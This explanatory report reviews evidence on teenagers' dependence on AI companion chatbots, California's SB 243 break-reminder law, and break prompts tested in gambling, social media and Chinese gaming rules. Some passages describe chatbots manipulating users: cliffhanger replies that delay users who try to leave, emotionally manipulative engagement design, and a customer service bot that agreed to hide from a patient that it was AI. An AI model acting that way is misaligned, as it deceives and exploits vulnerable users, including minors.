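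There is little evidence on whether adolescents become dependent on AI before or after they become anxious or depressed. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*, surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents, with an average age of 13, in spring and autumn 2022. They used a cross-lagged model to test whether anxious or depressed adolescents became more dependent on AI than their earlier dependence would predict, and whether dependent adolescents became more anxious or depressed than their earlier symptoms would predict.

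Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI. Using AI to escape problems or for social contact explained part of that link, while using it for entertainment or practical tasks did not. The share of participants classed as dependent rose from 17% to 24% between the spring and autumn surveys, but dependence in spring did not predict worse mental health in autumn.

Huang and colleagues concluded that there was no need for excessive panic. That was a reasonable reading of their data, but they collected the data before ChatGPT's release. Their definition of AI included voice assistants and social robots, and asking a smart speaker for company in 2022 was very different from falling in love with a Character.AI character in 2025. Two surveys a few months apart could also miss harm that appears within days or takes years to develop.

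A September 2026 review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues), called longitudinal evidence on mood and anxiety in adolescents "especially limited". It describes only one such study, the one by Huang and colleagues. Across studies, many of them of young adults, poor mental health was associated with using AI for emotional or social needs, but generally not with using it to learn.

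A more recent survey of adolescents, *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, found that those who reported emotional abuse were more dependent on AI. Because the survey was done at a single point in time, it can't show whether the abuse or the dependence came first. But it raises the possibility that some of the heaviest young users are children with little comfort at home, which would complicate the case for time limits. In Reddit posts, teenagers often gave distress or loneliness as a reason for starting to use chatbots, which is consistent with this possibility.

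### Time, attachment and rewards

Of the three routes to harm, attachment has the best causal evidence, but so far only for the first step, in which chatbots create attachment. In adults, a warmer chatbot style increases sadness at parting and the wish for more AI companionship, and personal conversations make people more willing to confide in AI. Children feel closer to a relational chatbot even after reading a few lines. No trial has shown that this attachment then harms the mental health of either group. The strongest sign that it might is that participants who discussed emotional topics fared slightly worse in Kirk and colleagues' trial, though they may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed.

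The evidence that spending more time with chatbots causes harm is correlational. Heavier users tend to be somewhat lonelier and more dependent, but troubled people also use chatbots more. The best study of adolescents found support only for problems leading to more use, not for use leading to problems. Long hours may still harm some children. The trials hardly tested this, because participants used chatbots for only minutes a day.

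None of these trials tested points, streaks or random rewards in a companion app. The word-game result weakly suggests that game-like design can form habits more readily than conversation does, but the games were not part of a chatbot. The case against selling card draws to 12-year-olds still depends mostly on research on loot boxes.

Time is a poor proxy for emotional risk. Everyone in Kirk and colleagues' trial was supposed to talk for the same five to ten minutes a day, yet some chatbots produced clearly more attachment than others. A timer would have recorded much the same use for every chatbot. A teenager who spends two hours on a Saturday writing a fantasy story with a chatbot would trigger a time limit, even if she would happily write it with a friend instead.

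Time is a better proxy for what use displaces. A child who chats until two in the morning on a school night is losing sleep whether or not he is attached to the character, and that is reason enough to stop him without evidence from a trial of loneliness. But if the concern is what use displaces, the hour matters more than the total. Forty minutes at 1 a.m. could do him more harm than two hours on Saturday afternoon, yet a limit that only counts minutes would treat the Saturday session as the greater risk.

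## California's three-hour break reminder

California's SB 243 requires companion chatbots to show minors a notice every three hours that suggests a break. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), it was the first state chatbot law with protections specifically for minors. Adam's Law, a later California statute, repeals the notice requirement, but its main duties do not begin until 1 July 2027.

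### What the law requires and who can enforce it

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), as enacted, requires operators to do three things for any user they know is a minor. They must disclose that the user is talking to AI. They must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. During "continuing" interactions, they must also show a clear notice at least once every three hours, which has to suggest a break and state that the chatbot is not human.

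The user can dismiss the notice and keep chatting. It must appear "by default", which implies that someone may switch it off, but the law doesn't specify whether the child or a parent can do so, or only the operator.

The law does not require operators to check users' ages. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that whether an operator "knows" a user is a minor may depend on what information the operator collects and on a separate California law about age assurance. A child who gives a false age may never get the break reminder.

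Only people who have suffered an "injury in fact" can sue under SB 243. They can seek a court order, legal fees and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If a court counted each missed notice as a violation, failing to show one child ten notices could cost an operator $10,000. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that operators would face lawsuits over trivial glitches, such as a late notice.

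The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion Chatbots* (2025) largely answers that objection. It explains that a user could sue only if the violation caused her a concrete harm, such as a worsened mental health condition. A missing notice alone would not be enough. When a break reminder failed to appear, she would probably have to argue that she would have stopped chatting if she had seen it. That would be difficult to prove, because hardly anyone has measured how often such reminders work.

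SB 243 does not assign any agency to check the reminders. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, but only on crisis referrals and their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The reports will not include how many minors saw a break reminder or what they did next.

### How the ban on rewards disappeared

The bill originally would have changed how companion chatbots work. The version analysed in April in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions", which is a variable reward schedule. Operators also had to stop chatbots from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Both duties covered users of all ages. The California branch of the American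 Academy of Pediatrics specifically praised these duties, arguing that variable rewards can lead to compulsive use.

The clause on engagement was very broad. It would probably have covered Chai's reply filter and cliffhangers when a user says goodbye, and it might also have covered a friendly follow-up question. The clause on rewards may have been too narrow. It applied to rewards from the chatbot, so an operator could have argued that a daily gift from the app itself, like Replika's, did not count.

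The ban stayed in the bill until shortly before the final votes. In July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) described the ban's target as "engagement-maximizing strategies that manipulate users emotionally". Three Assembly committees approved the bill with the ban in it. After the last committee vote, staff wrote an analysis for the full Assembly, the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), and the ban was still in the bill at its first edition. Legislators amended the bill on 4 September, and the later edition of that analysis no longer includes the ban. The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 1 on 10 September, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day.

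The break reminder came from the same amendments. Until then, the three-hour notice had only told users that the chatbot was not human.

| Subject | Version of 3 July | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable rewards | Operator must take reasonable steps to prevent them | No rule |
| Encouraging more use | Operator must take reasonable steps to prevent it | No rule |
| Three-hour notice | All users, AI status only | Known minors, AI status and a break |
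| Audits | Regular, by an independent third party | None |
| Annual report | How often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often chatbots raised the subject | Number of crisis referrals, and the operator's procedures |

The legislature's analyses give no reason for dropping the ban. The September edition summarises the recent amendments without mentioning it. *A California bill that would regulate AI companion chatbots* (2025), a TechCrunch article by Rebecca Bellan, uses the ban as its example of requirements that amendments had "whittled down". The article also quotes a comment that the amended bill strikes "the right balance" without asking companies for the impossible, but the comment is about the whole bill rather than the ban.

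Free speech concerns are the most likely explanation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the ban restricted speech and would face strict scrutiny, the hardest test in US constitutional law. To pass, a state must show that a restriction serves a compelling purpose and is narrowly tailored to it. The group doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify keeping such chatbots from all users, "especially adults".

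If that was the reason, legislators gave up more than the objection required. They limited the three-hour notice to minors in the same amendments and could have limited the ban that way too. A ban for minors alone might still have failed in court, but the state would have had a stronger case for it.

Industry pressure may also have contributed to the removal of the ban on rewards. TechNet and its allies opposed the bill throughout, though the objections in the two Assembly floor analyses concern its definitions, notices, audits and private lawsuits rather than that ban. Some supporters withdrew because of the amendments, including the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, which warned that the weakened bill would give parents "a false sense of protection". Its letter discussed four other changes but not the loss of the reward ban.

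The final bill analysis, the California Senate Rules Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), still includes the Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection to the ban, although the bill no longer contained the ban. The public record suggests that legislators dropped this rule, the one most directly aimed at engagement-maximising design, with very little debate.

### When an interaction is "continuing"

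The enacted law does not define "continuing", the word that determines who sees the reminder. Suppose a 15-year-old chats with a companion for five hours in one day, in six 50-minute sessions with an hour between them. Her twin brother chats once, for 190 minutes. The number of reminders each of them sees depends on how the operator interprets the law.

| How the operator counts three hours | Sister: six 50-minute sessions | Brother: one 190-minute session |
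|---|---|---|
| Use without a long pause | 0 | 1 |
| Total use that day | 1, during her fourth session | 1 |
| Time since the conversation began or the last reminder, including pauses | 2, as she starts her third and fifth sessions | 1 |

On the narrowest reading, the sister uses the app for almost two hours longer than her brother and never sees a reminder. An operator that wants to interrupt its users as little as possible has a reason to prefer that reading.

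The wording gives this reading some support. SB 243 defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to sustain a relationship "across multiple interactions", so an interaction must be shorter than the relationship. Earlier drafts also required a notice at the beginning of every interaction, which would make little sense if one interaction could last for months. But neither passage specifies how long a pause must be to end an interaction. The reminder's purpose also weighs against this reading, since a child who has chatted for five hours needs a break at least as much as one who has chatted for three.

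Three hours is also a long time by the legislature's own figures. According to the analysis for the full Assembly, Character.AI's users spent an average of about two hours a day on the app, so a typical user would not have reached three hours even if all of that time came in one sitting. The heaviest user in the Aura logs averaged slightly less than three hours a day. Some children probably passed three hours on their days of heaviest use, but the reminder would miss nearly everyone else. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis discusses the notice in detail but gives no reason for choosing three hours.

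Session length may be the wrong trigger for a break reminder. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who considered themselves dependent typically used a chatbot several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others. Dependent users were also more likely to have increased their use a lot. Session length did not differ clearly between the two groups, a finding the researchers contrast with laws that focus on long sessions.

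That is a reason to count visits as well as minutes, but it is weak evidence about companion chatbots. None of the participants was a minor, and only five of the dependent ones used chatbots for company. Many of the rest were worried about relying on AI for schoolwork or decisions. Milton and colleagues reported only fairly large differences between the groups, so they may have left out a smaller difference in session length.

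Other states have chosen different intervals and messages, and their rules cover different users. The last column shows how many reminders the brother would see during his 190-minute session, not counting any notice at the start.

| Law | Starts | Who gets the reminder | Interval | Suggests a break? | Reminders in 190 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Known minors | 3 hours | Yes | 1 |
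| Oregon | January 2027 | Minors | 3 hours | Yes | 1 |
| Washington, rule for minors | January 2027 | Minors | 1 hour | No | 3 |
| New York, 2025 law | 2025 | All users | 3 hours | No | 1 |

New York avoids having to identify minors by requiring reminders for all users. Washington's hourly reminder reaches many more sessions than a three-hour one, but it would still miss all six of the sister's sessions if every hour-long pause reset the timer. The 30-minute interval in the GUARD Act, the bill before Congress, would produce one reminder in each of them.

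### Telling users that the chatbot is not human

California's notice combines two messages that are meant to work differently. The reminder that the chatbot is AI is meant to weaken attachment or correct a false belief, while the break reminder is meant to interrupt use, which it could do even for someone who knows what a chatbot is.

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, criticised reminders that a chatbot is an AI in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. According to the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, their main argument is that people already know this. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots understand that their companions are not human but still become strongly attached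 to them.

They also think the reminders could backfire. People often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and won't judge them or gossip about them at school. Confiding in someone tends to strengthen attachment, so a reminder that the listener is a machine could encourage the closeness that legislators want to prevent.

They also worry that reminders could cause distress. Some users take comfort from a chatbot while feeling sad that it is not a person. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo said that a reminder could make someone with nobody else to rely on feel more alone. She and Laestadius fear that, in the most extreme case, it could contribute to suicidal thoughts in a user who wants to join the chatbot in its world. They point to a young person who expressed this wish in a final message before dying by suicide.

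There is much stronger evidence that people already know a chatbot isn't human than that reminders hurt them. One message shows that a young person had this wish, but not that a reminder would have strengthened it. The argument about confiding combines two findings, neither of which comes from an experiment comparing users who got reminders with users who didn't. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo present these harms as possibilities and call for research into when to send reminders and when to pause them.

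Teenagers' Reddit posts suggest why a reminder might do little. Namvarpour and colleagues trace the sense of a two-way relationship in these posts to three things: the chatbot responds to what the user has just written, seems to share a past with them, and comes across as a particular individual. None of these requires the user to think that the chatbot is human, so a reminder that it isn't leaves all three in place.

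*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested an AI label in a political persuasion experiment, in which 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no label. Another saw a card and a banner with an "AI-generated" label. A third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which were to persuade them and to hide that aim.

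In every group, 98% to 99% of participants said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the group without a label remembered seeing one. The label had no meaningful effect on how much people changed their minds or how warmly they felt towards the chatbot. The instructions cut the change in people's views by about half and lowered their warmth ratings of the chatbot by 5 points on a 100-point scale.

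This supports Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's claim that the notice adds little for most people. It also suggests that a more useful message would tell users that the app chooses replies to keep them chatting, if it does, because fewer of them are likely to know that. But the participants were adults who exchanged a few messages about public policy, so the result may not hold for a 13-year-old who has talked to the same character for months.

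Supporters of SB 243 made their case in 2025, before the opinion paper appeared. The California State Association of Psychiatrists wanted clear reminders that chatbots are not human, to help protect minors from excessive engagement and other risks. The Assembly's privacy committee argued that many chatbots are hard to recognise as machines, and cited a customer service bot that agreed to hide from a patient that it was AI. Legislators also had reports of a Belgian man who came to believe that a chatbot called Eliza was a real person and later took his own life.

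The best reply to the critics is that even 1% of a very large user base is a lot of people, and that those who are confused may be at the greatest risk. This is a good reason to show a notice at the start of a conversation, but a weaker reason to repeat it every hour or every three hours to people who understood it the first time.

Kim, Xie and Yang found that children felt less close to a more transparent chatbot, but this gives the notice only limited support because that chatbot was impersonal throughout. The situation is very different when a pop-up says a chatbot is software after the chatbot has been saying "I love you" for three hours.

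A fixed timer also fits badly with the advice to choose the moment carefully. If a boy is telling a chatbot about being bullied when his three hours are up, California's law still requires the notice. An operator could show it earlier, at a calmer point in the conversation, because the law requires it "at least" every three hours. But the notice must include both the break message and the reminder that the chatbot is not human.

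### Asking users to take a break

A conversation with a chatbot has no natural end, so a break reminder creates a point at which the user has to decide whether to go on. A teenager who has lost track of time may welcome the reminder, but one who is using the chatbot to avoid going to bed may dismiss it without reading it.

Character.AI had its hourly notice before California's law took effect, and OpenAI voluntarily added break prompts to ChatGPT in August 2025. During a long session, a ChatGPT pop-up asks whether it is a good time for a break, and the user can choose to keep chatting. Neither company appears to have published how many people stop when they see the notice, how long they stay away or whether the effect wears off.

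No published trial appears to have tested a break reminder in a chatbot, with adults or with minors. The nearest research concerns other ways of slowing people down. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists many such designs, most of which try to make people think before they accept an AI's answer. One hides the AI's suggestion for 30 seconds. Another, closer to a break reminder, gradually obscures the screen or shuts it down after prolonged unintended use, which gives the user time to finish. This puts much more pressure on the user than a notice they can dismiss.

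Informing users may not make them leave. In the persuasion experiment, participants who knew that the chatbot was trying to persuade them wrote slightly more messages and spent more time in the conversation than those who saw no label. Some may have stayed to argue. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required everyone to chat for at least two rounds, so the experiment does not show how many would have refused to start.

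SB 243 also allows the chatbot to undermine the reminder. If a girl sees the notice at 11 p.m. and types that she should probably take a break, the chatbot can reply that it has one more thing to tell her, and the operator has still met its duty to remind her. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, replies of this kind were the most effective at delaying adults' departure. A clause against encouraging more engagement might have prevented this, but legislators removed it in the same amendments that added the break message.

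Any large operator could easily test the reminder by randomly assigning adult users to see a break message, an AI-status message, both or neither after an hour of use. It could then compare how many stopped within ten minutes, how long they chatted over the following week and how lonely they felt. Testing the messages separately and together would show whether one undermines the other. A trial with minors would need parental consent and closer supervision, but the adult results would at least show whether people tend to stop or dismiss the notice. Until someone runs such a trial, the best available evidence comes from similar prompts for gamblers and social media users.

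## Break prompts tested on gamblers and social media users

In 2011 the Austrian gambling site win2day began interrupting anyone who had played 1,000 online slot games in a row, which takes about an hour. A box in the middle of the screen read "You have now played 1,000 slot games. Do you want to continue?" and stayed there until the player pressed yes or no. Like California's three-hour break reminder, it appeared only after long use, and a single click dismissed it.

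*Is "pop-up" messaging in online slot machine gambling effective* (Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths, 2014) compared 400,000 playing sessions from before the pop-up was introduced with 400,000 from after. About 1% of the sessions in each sample reached 1,000 games, and the researchers counted how many of those ended at exactly that point. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) used the same method to test a longer message introduced in September 2013, apparently on the same site. The new message added that only a few people play so many games, that the chance of winning doesn't rise with time and that taking a break often helps.

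| Comparison | Sessions ending at the 1,000th game | Relative effect | Absolute effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message, then the simple message | 5 of 4,220 (0.12%), then 45 of 4,205 (1.07%) | 9 times as many | +0.95 percentage points |
| Simple message, then the longer one | 75 of 11,232 (0.67%), then 169 of 11,878 (1.42%) | 2.1 times as many | +0.76 percentage points |

The ninefold increase amounts to about one more stop for every 105 messages. The longer message doubled the share of players who stopped, but more than 98% still carried on. Of the 71 players who stopped at the simple message at least once, 59 ignored it on another occasion.

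Neither study assigned players at random, but the messages almost certainly caused the extra stops, because there was no similar jump in sessions ending a few games earlier or later. Why the longer message did better is less clear. It changed several things at once, and regular players may have read it only because it was new. The simple message ended 1.07% of long sessions in the first study but only 0.67% in the second, possibly because players had got used to it or because the samples differed.

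Both studies measured only what players did when the message appeared. They don't show whether the players who stopped came back ten minutes later or how much they gambled that week.

### Effects on total gambling

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Do behaviorally informed pop-up messages curb problematic gambling behavior?* (2023) reports two randomised trials on a total of 14,153 customers of a casino site and a betting site. One group on each site got a "reality check" after every hour of continuous play. It showed how long they had been logged in, how much they had bet and how much they had won or lost, with buttons to log out or continue. Other groups saw tips on healthy gambling, a warning that their play had increased or a fortnightly summary of their activity. A control group saw none of these.

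No message reduced the amount people bet, the time they spent or the number of bets they placed. Casino players who got the reality check bet 4.5% more than the control group, and sports bettors bet 2.1% more, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Casino players who got the warning about increased play bet 8.9% more. That difference was statistically significant, but the authority made a dozen such comparisons, so one significant result by chance would not be very surprising.

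These findings are compatible with the Austrian ones. If a message ends one more long session in a hundred, total betting over several weeks will hardly change. The Danish averages probably also included many people who never saw the reality check because they never played for a full hour. Both sites had been showing it before the trials began, so the control group lost a pop-up they were used to. The trials are therefore better evidence about the effect of a familiar notice than of a new one.

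The authority's result also carries weight because it comes from a different team. The review *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators* notes that most studies of such tools using operators' data involve Auer and Griffiths. Auer is a director of a company that works on responsible gambling, and Malischnig worked for the operator that supplied the data for the 2014 study.

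### Compulsory breaks

Some gambling operators lock players out temporarily instead of asking them to stop. In 2020 Norway's national operator, Norsk Tipping, already imposed a 90-second break after an hour of continuous play. *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that randomly assigned the operator's customers, for about a month, to breaks of 90 seconds, 5 minutes or 15 minutes. The researchers measured how long people waited to play again after the break.

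Longer mandatory breaks led to longer voluntary pauses afterwards. Among players who usually resumed quickly, the 15-minute break increased the voluntary pause by 1,863%. These players had typically resumed within about ten seconds, so a twentyfold increase amounts to little more than three minutes. Among players overall, the median voluntary pause was under two minutes after the two shorter breaks and more than six minutes after the longest, according to a summary of the trial's first results in Auer and Griffiths (2022), *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*.

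Most of the effect disappeared when the operator went back to 90-second breaks. Only players who had had more than nine of the 15-minute breaks still paused for clearly longer afterwards. The longer breaks did not drive customers away, as about 97% of every group gambled again after the experiment. Every group had some kind of break, so the trial can't show whether a 90-second break is better than none.

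Auer and Griffiths' own study examined a much longer break. In August 2021 the online casino operator Skillonnet began locking British customers out for an hour when they made their tenth deposit of the day. Among customers who reached a tenth deposit, the share who placed no further bets that day rose from 0.1% to 45%, and the share who made no further deposits rose from 27% to 68%.

These effects are far larger than those of any message, though the measure somewhat overstates the break's effect. It counts only bets placed before midnight, so a player whose hour-long break began at 11.15 p.m. would count as having stopped even if he bet again when it ended. The benefit did not carry over to the next day, when the share who deposited was about the same as before and the share who bet rose from 66% to 71%.

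A break can also make people more eager to continue. In a laboratory experiment that Auer and Griffiths summarise, 141 students played simulated blackjack for 15 minutes, and those who then had an eight-minute break reported stronger cravings to gamble than those who had a three-minute break or none. The students were not regular casino customers, so the result is only a reason for caution about breaks.

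In *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, Riley, Oakes and Lawn (2024) reviewed 55 studies of protective tools, including nine on pop-up messages and four on forced breaks. They judged the evidence on both "mixed and inconclusive", but thought breaks of about an hour might work better than those of about a minute. Their suggestion is reasonable because the only large effect on gambling later the same day came from the longest break.

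### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

The best-known prompt for minors is TikTok's. According to KEYT, users under 18 who reach 60 minutes in a day must enter a passcode to continue. Entering the passcode takes slightly more effort than pressing "yes", but the teenager can do it immediately.

Kentucky sued TikTok in October 2024, and reporters found that they could read passages of the complaint that the state had tried to black out. According to Louisville Public Media (2024), those passages describe an internal experiment in which teenagers' average time on the app fell from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, a reduction of about 1.4%.

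The complaint also alleges that TikTok judged the prompt by three other measures, the first being whether press coverage of it increased public trust in the app. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* also reports an allegation that the company planned to "revisit the design" if the prompt cut teenagers' use by more than 10%. On these figures, a 10% cut would have been about 11 minutes a day, roughly seven times the drop the company found.

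TikTok's spokesman told NPR that the complaint selected misleading quotations and took outdated documents out of context. That may be true of the remarks about public trust, but he gave no other estimate of how much the prompt reduced use. The public accounts also omit how TikTok ran the experiment and how many teenagers reached 60 minutes. If half of them saw the prompt on a typical day, the average reduction among those who did would be about three minutes.

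### Delays before an app opens

The phone app one sec interrupts users when they try to open an app they have chosen to restrict. It makes them wait briefly, shows a prompt to reflect and offers a button to cancel. *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (2023) followed 280 users for six weeks and found that they cancelled 36% of their attempts to open a restricted app.

These users had installed the app themselves and chosen which other apps it interrupted, so they presumably already wanted to cut down. A teenager who doesn't see her use as a problem might wait out the delay every time. In a separate online experiment, the researchers tested the three parts of the pop-up. The option to turn back had the largest effect and the delay also helped, but the message asking people to reflect did not.

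In a later trial, reported in the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025), 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17 installed the app one sec, which recorded their social media use for two weeks without interfering. The authority then randomly assigned them to one of three versions for four weeks. The first made them wait six seconds every time they opened a social media app. The second asked them each time how long they planned to stay and reminded them if they went over. The third asked them, every fifth time they opened one, why they were there and how they felt.

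The reflection questions made little difference. The other two versions had large effects, which began at once and lasted for the full four weeks.

| Change from the first two weeks | Six-second wait | Planned time, with a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time on social media | −36% | −31% |
| Daily time, heavy users | −42% | −37% |
| Time during school hours | −39% | −40% |
| Number of sessions | −59% | −38% |
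| Average session length | +40% | +27% |

For someone who spent three hours a day on social media, the six-second wait would save about 65 minutes. The teenagers also gained nearly 16 minutes of uninterrupted time at night. The authority takes this as a sign of more sleep, although it measured when they used their phones, not when they slept. Sessions got longer, so both measures would have failed under a rule that counted only long sessions, even though total use fell by about a third.

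The trial had no group without any prompt, but the reflection group came close to one and its use barely changed, so a general decline is unlikely to explain the results. It is less clear how far the results apply to other teenagers, because the participants had agreed to install an app that interrupted them. They could also have switched to a laptop, which one sec did not monitor. Two of the groups cut their use by roughly an hour a day, but the teenagers' ratings of their own well-being did not change. Four weeks may be too short to see an effect, but the finding is a reason not to assume that any drop in use will make teenagers feel better.

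### What makes a prompt stronger or weaker

TikTok's prompt reduced teenagers' time by 1.4% and the six-second wait reduced it by 36%. A prompt may work better before use than during it, because a person who has not yet opened the app has nothing to break off. The two measures also differed in how often they appeared. TikTok's prompt came up after an hour, while teenagers in the Danish trial made about 25 visits a day to Snapchat alone, so the wait gave them dozens of chances to change their minds. No trial has compared the same prompt before and during use.

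The wording of a break prompt seems to make little difference. More than 98% of players kept playing even after seeing the most effective rewording in the gambling studies, and requests to reflect did little in either test of the one sec app. Laws that specify what a notice must say but leave everything else to the operator may therefore have little effect.

How easily a user can dismiss a prompt probably matters more, though adding an easy way to leave may help as much as making the prompt hard to dismiss. In the Norwegian trial, one group's 90-second break also included a log-out button, and those players were less likely to wait for the countdown to end. Players who pressed the button stayed away longest, perhaps because they already wanted to stop. The Danish authority made its gambling messages easy to dismiss so that it could test the information without the annoyance, and the information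 alone had no effect.

Repeating a prompt can make it more or less effective. Frequent interruptions create more opportunities to stop, and the teenagers' response to the six-second wait did not fade within a month. But people can learn to click without reading. *What is known about population level programs designed to address gambling-related harm* describes an experiment in which pop-ups irritated most of the gamblers who saw them. *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts* (Peña-Albert, Ingram and colleagues, 2026) notes that apps meant to limit phone use have persistent trouble keeping users engaged.

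Prompts seem most effective when they remind people of a limit they set themselves. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes an experiment by Stewart and Wohl in which 59 students chose a spending limit before playing a simulated slot machine. Of those who got a reminder, 90% kept to their limit, compared with 43% of those who got none. Both groups had set limits, so a difference in motivation is unlikely to explain the result. The experiment was small, and stopping may be easier on a simulated machine than on a real one.

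*Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* reports a larger test of the same idea. In a randomised trial of an app called Wellspent, users set time limits for the social media apps that troubled them most and got a full-screen message when they reached a limit. They spent less time on those apps than the control group did. In the Danish trial, setting a planned time cut use by 36% among teenagers with low self-control, compared with 25% among those with high self-control.

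An operator could apply this to a companion chatbot by asking a teenager at the start how long she wants to chat and reminding her when that time is up. A reminder such as "You planned to stop at half past nine" gives her a reason of her own to leave, unlike a notice after three hours.

### Why a chatbot might be different

None of these trials involved a chatbot, so the following points are reasoning and not findings.

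Unlike a slot machine, a companion chatbot can discuss the break prompt that interrupts it, and the user may well ask it what to do. The chatbot could undermine the prompt with a cliffhanger, or it could end the scene and say good night, which might make the prompt work better than any pop-up on a gambling site. The same notice could therefore have very different effects in different apps.

Some people also turn to a companion chatbot for comfort. A boy who is upset about school may take a suggestion to stop as a sign that the chatbot is tired of him, and a forced break could cut him off when he has nobody else to talk to. Gamblers sometimes play to escape their problems too, but a slot machine doesn't appear to listen to them as a chatbot does. Forced breaks would need an exception for users in crisis, but a teenager might learn to claim a crisis to keep chatting.

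Because gambling involves money, break prompts could work better or worse on gamblers than on chatbot users. A gambler who sees that he has lost €200 has an obvious reason to quit that a chatbot user lacks. But the chatbot user also has no losses to win back, so she may find it easier to leave.

A delay before the app opens might work much better for some companion users than for others. Six seconds is an obstacle for someone who checks an app 25 times a day out of habit, as some companion users do, but someone starting a two-hour role-play would barely notice it.

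## China's playing-time limits for games and its reminder rule for companion chatbots

Most of the prompts tested on gamblers and social media users left the decision to stop with the user. China takes that decision away from minors who play online games by requiring companies to shut them out once their time is up. Its rules for companion chatbots, in force since July 2026, require a reminder every two hours but set no maximum time for anyone.

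### From 90 minutes a day to three hours a week

From November 2019, China's National Press and Publication Administration, which oversees publishing and games, limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. From September 2021, it allowed them to play only between 8 and 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. This cut the allowance for a week without public holidays from ten and a half hours to three.

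Game companies enforce the limits day to day. They must register players under their real names, identify those under 18 and cut them off when their permitted time ends. National and local press and publication offices supervise the companies and act against those that fail to comply.

### Seven billion hours of play, but no ages

Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test of these limits, reported in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*. Unity, whose software many developers use to build games, gave them records of 7 billion hours of play in China. The records cover more than a million games and 2.4 billion player profiles over the 11 weeks before and 11 weeks after the 2019 limit began.

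The researchers defined heavy play as a profile logging at least four hours a day on at least six days in a week. A minor whose game complied with the 2019 rule could not reach that level. The researchers repeated the comparison for the 2021 rule at the request of reviewers.

| Measure | 11 weeks before | 11 weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 rule: profiles playing heavily in a given week | 0.77% | 0.88% |
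| 2019 rule: average play per week | 1.64 hours | 1.76 hours |
| 2021 rule: profiles playing heavily in a given week | 0.44% | 0.59% |
| 2021 rule: average play per week | 1.29 hours | 1.51 hours |

Heavy play rose slightly both times. Zendle and colleagues do not conclude that the 2019 limit backfired, because heavy play rose by more over the same weeks in Belgium, Poland, Russia and other countries that the rule did not cover. They also followed 10,000 profiles that were active in all 22 weeks and had connected only from China before the rule. These profiles could connect from anywhere afterwards, so the sample could include players who had begun to disguise their location. Heavy play did not fall in this group either.

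The main weakness is that the records do not include players' ages. The rule applied only to minors, and most players were probably adults. Tencent, one of China's biggest games companies, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of the time spent on its games in September 2020. If minors also made up 6.4% of the heavy players in the Unity data, and the rule had stopped all of them, heavy play would have fallen from 0.77% to 0.72%. If minors had made up a quarter, it would have fallen to 0.58%.

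The researchers had decided in advance to count only a halving of the odds of heavy play as important, so a rule that worked perfectly on minors would have failed their test in both cases. The smaller fall would also have been hard to see, because the odds of heavy play fell by as much as 39% or rose by as much as 68% depending on which week before the rule they compared with which week after it.

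Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that minors may have played less while adults played more, though they think the most likely explanation is that the limits didn't work. Their data fit that explanation but give little reason to prefer it. The study is good evidence that the limits did not reduce heavy play overall among players of these games, but it shows little about their effect on minors.

Each profile in Unity's records also covers only one person in one game, so someone who spends two hours a day on each of three games appears as three moderate players. The records come mainly from small developers. Large companies such as Tencent have reported complying with the rules, and some children may have moved from their games to smaller ones that did not check ages.

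### What children reported, and whose accounts they used

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, surveyed 459 adolescents in rural China, with an average age of 14, in September 2021 and again six and twelve months later. Among those who scored as addicted to their smartphones at the start, reported playing time fell from 3.5 hours a week to 2.6 over the year. Among the others, it fell from 2.7 hours to 2.4.

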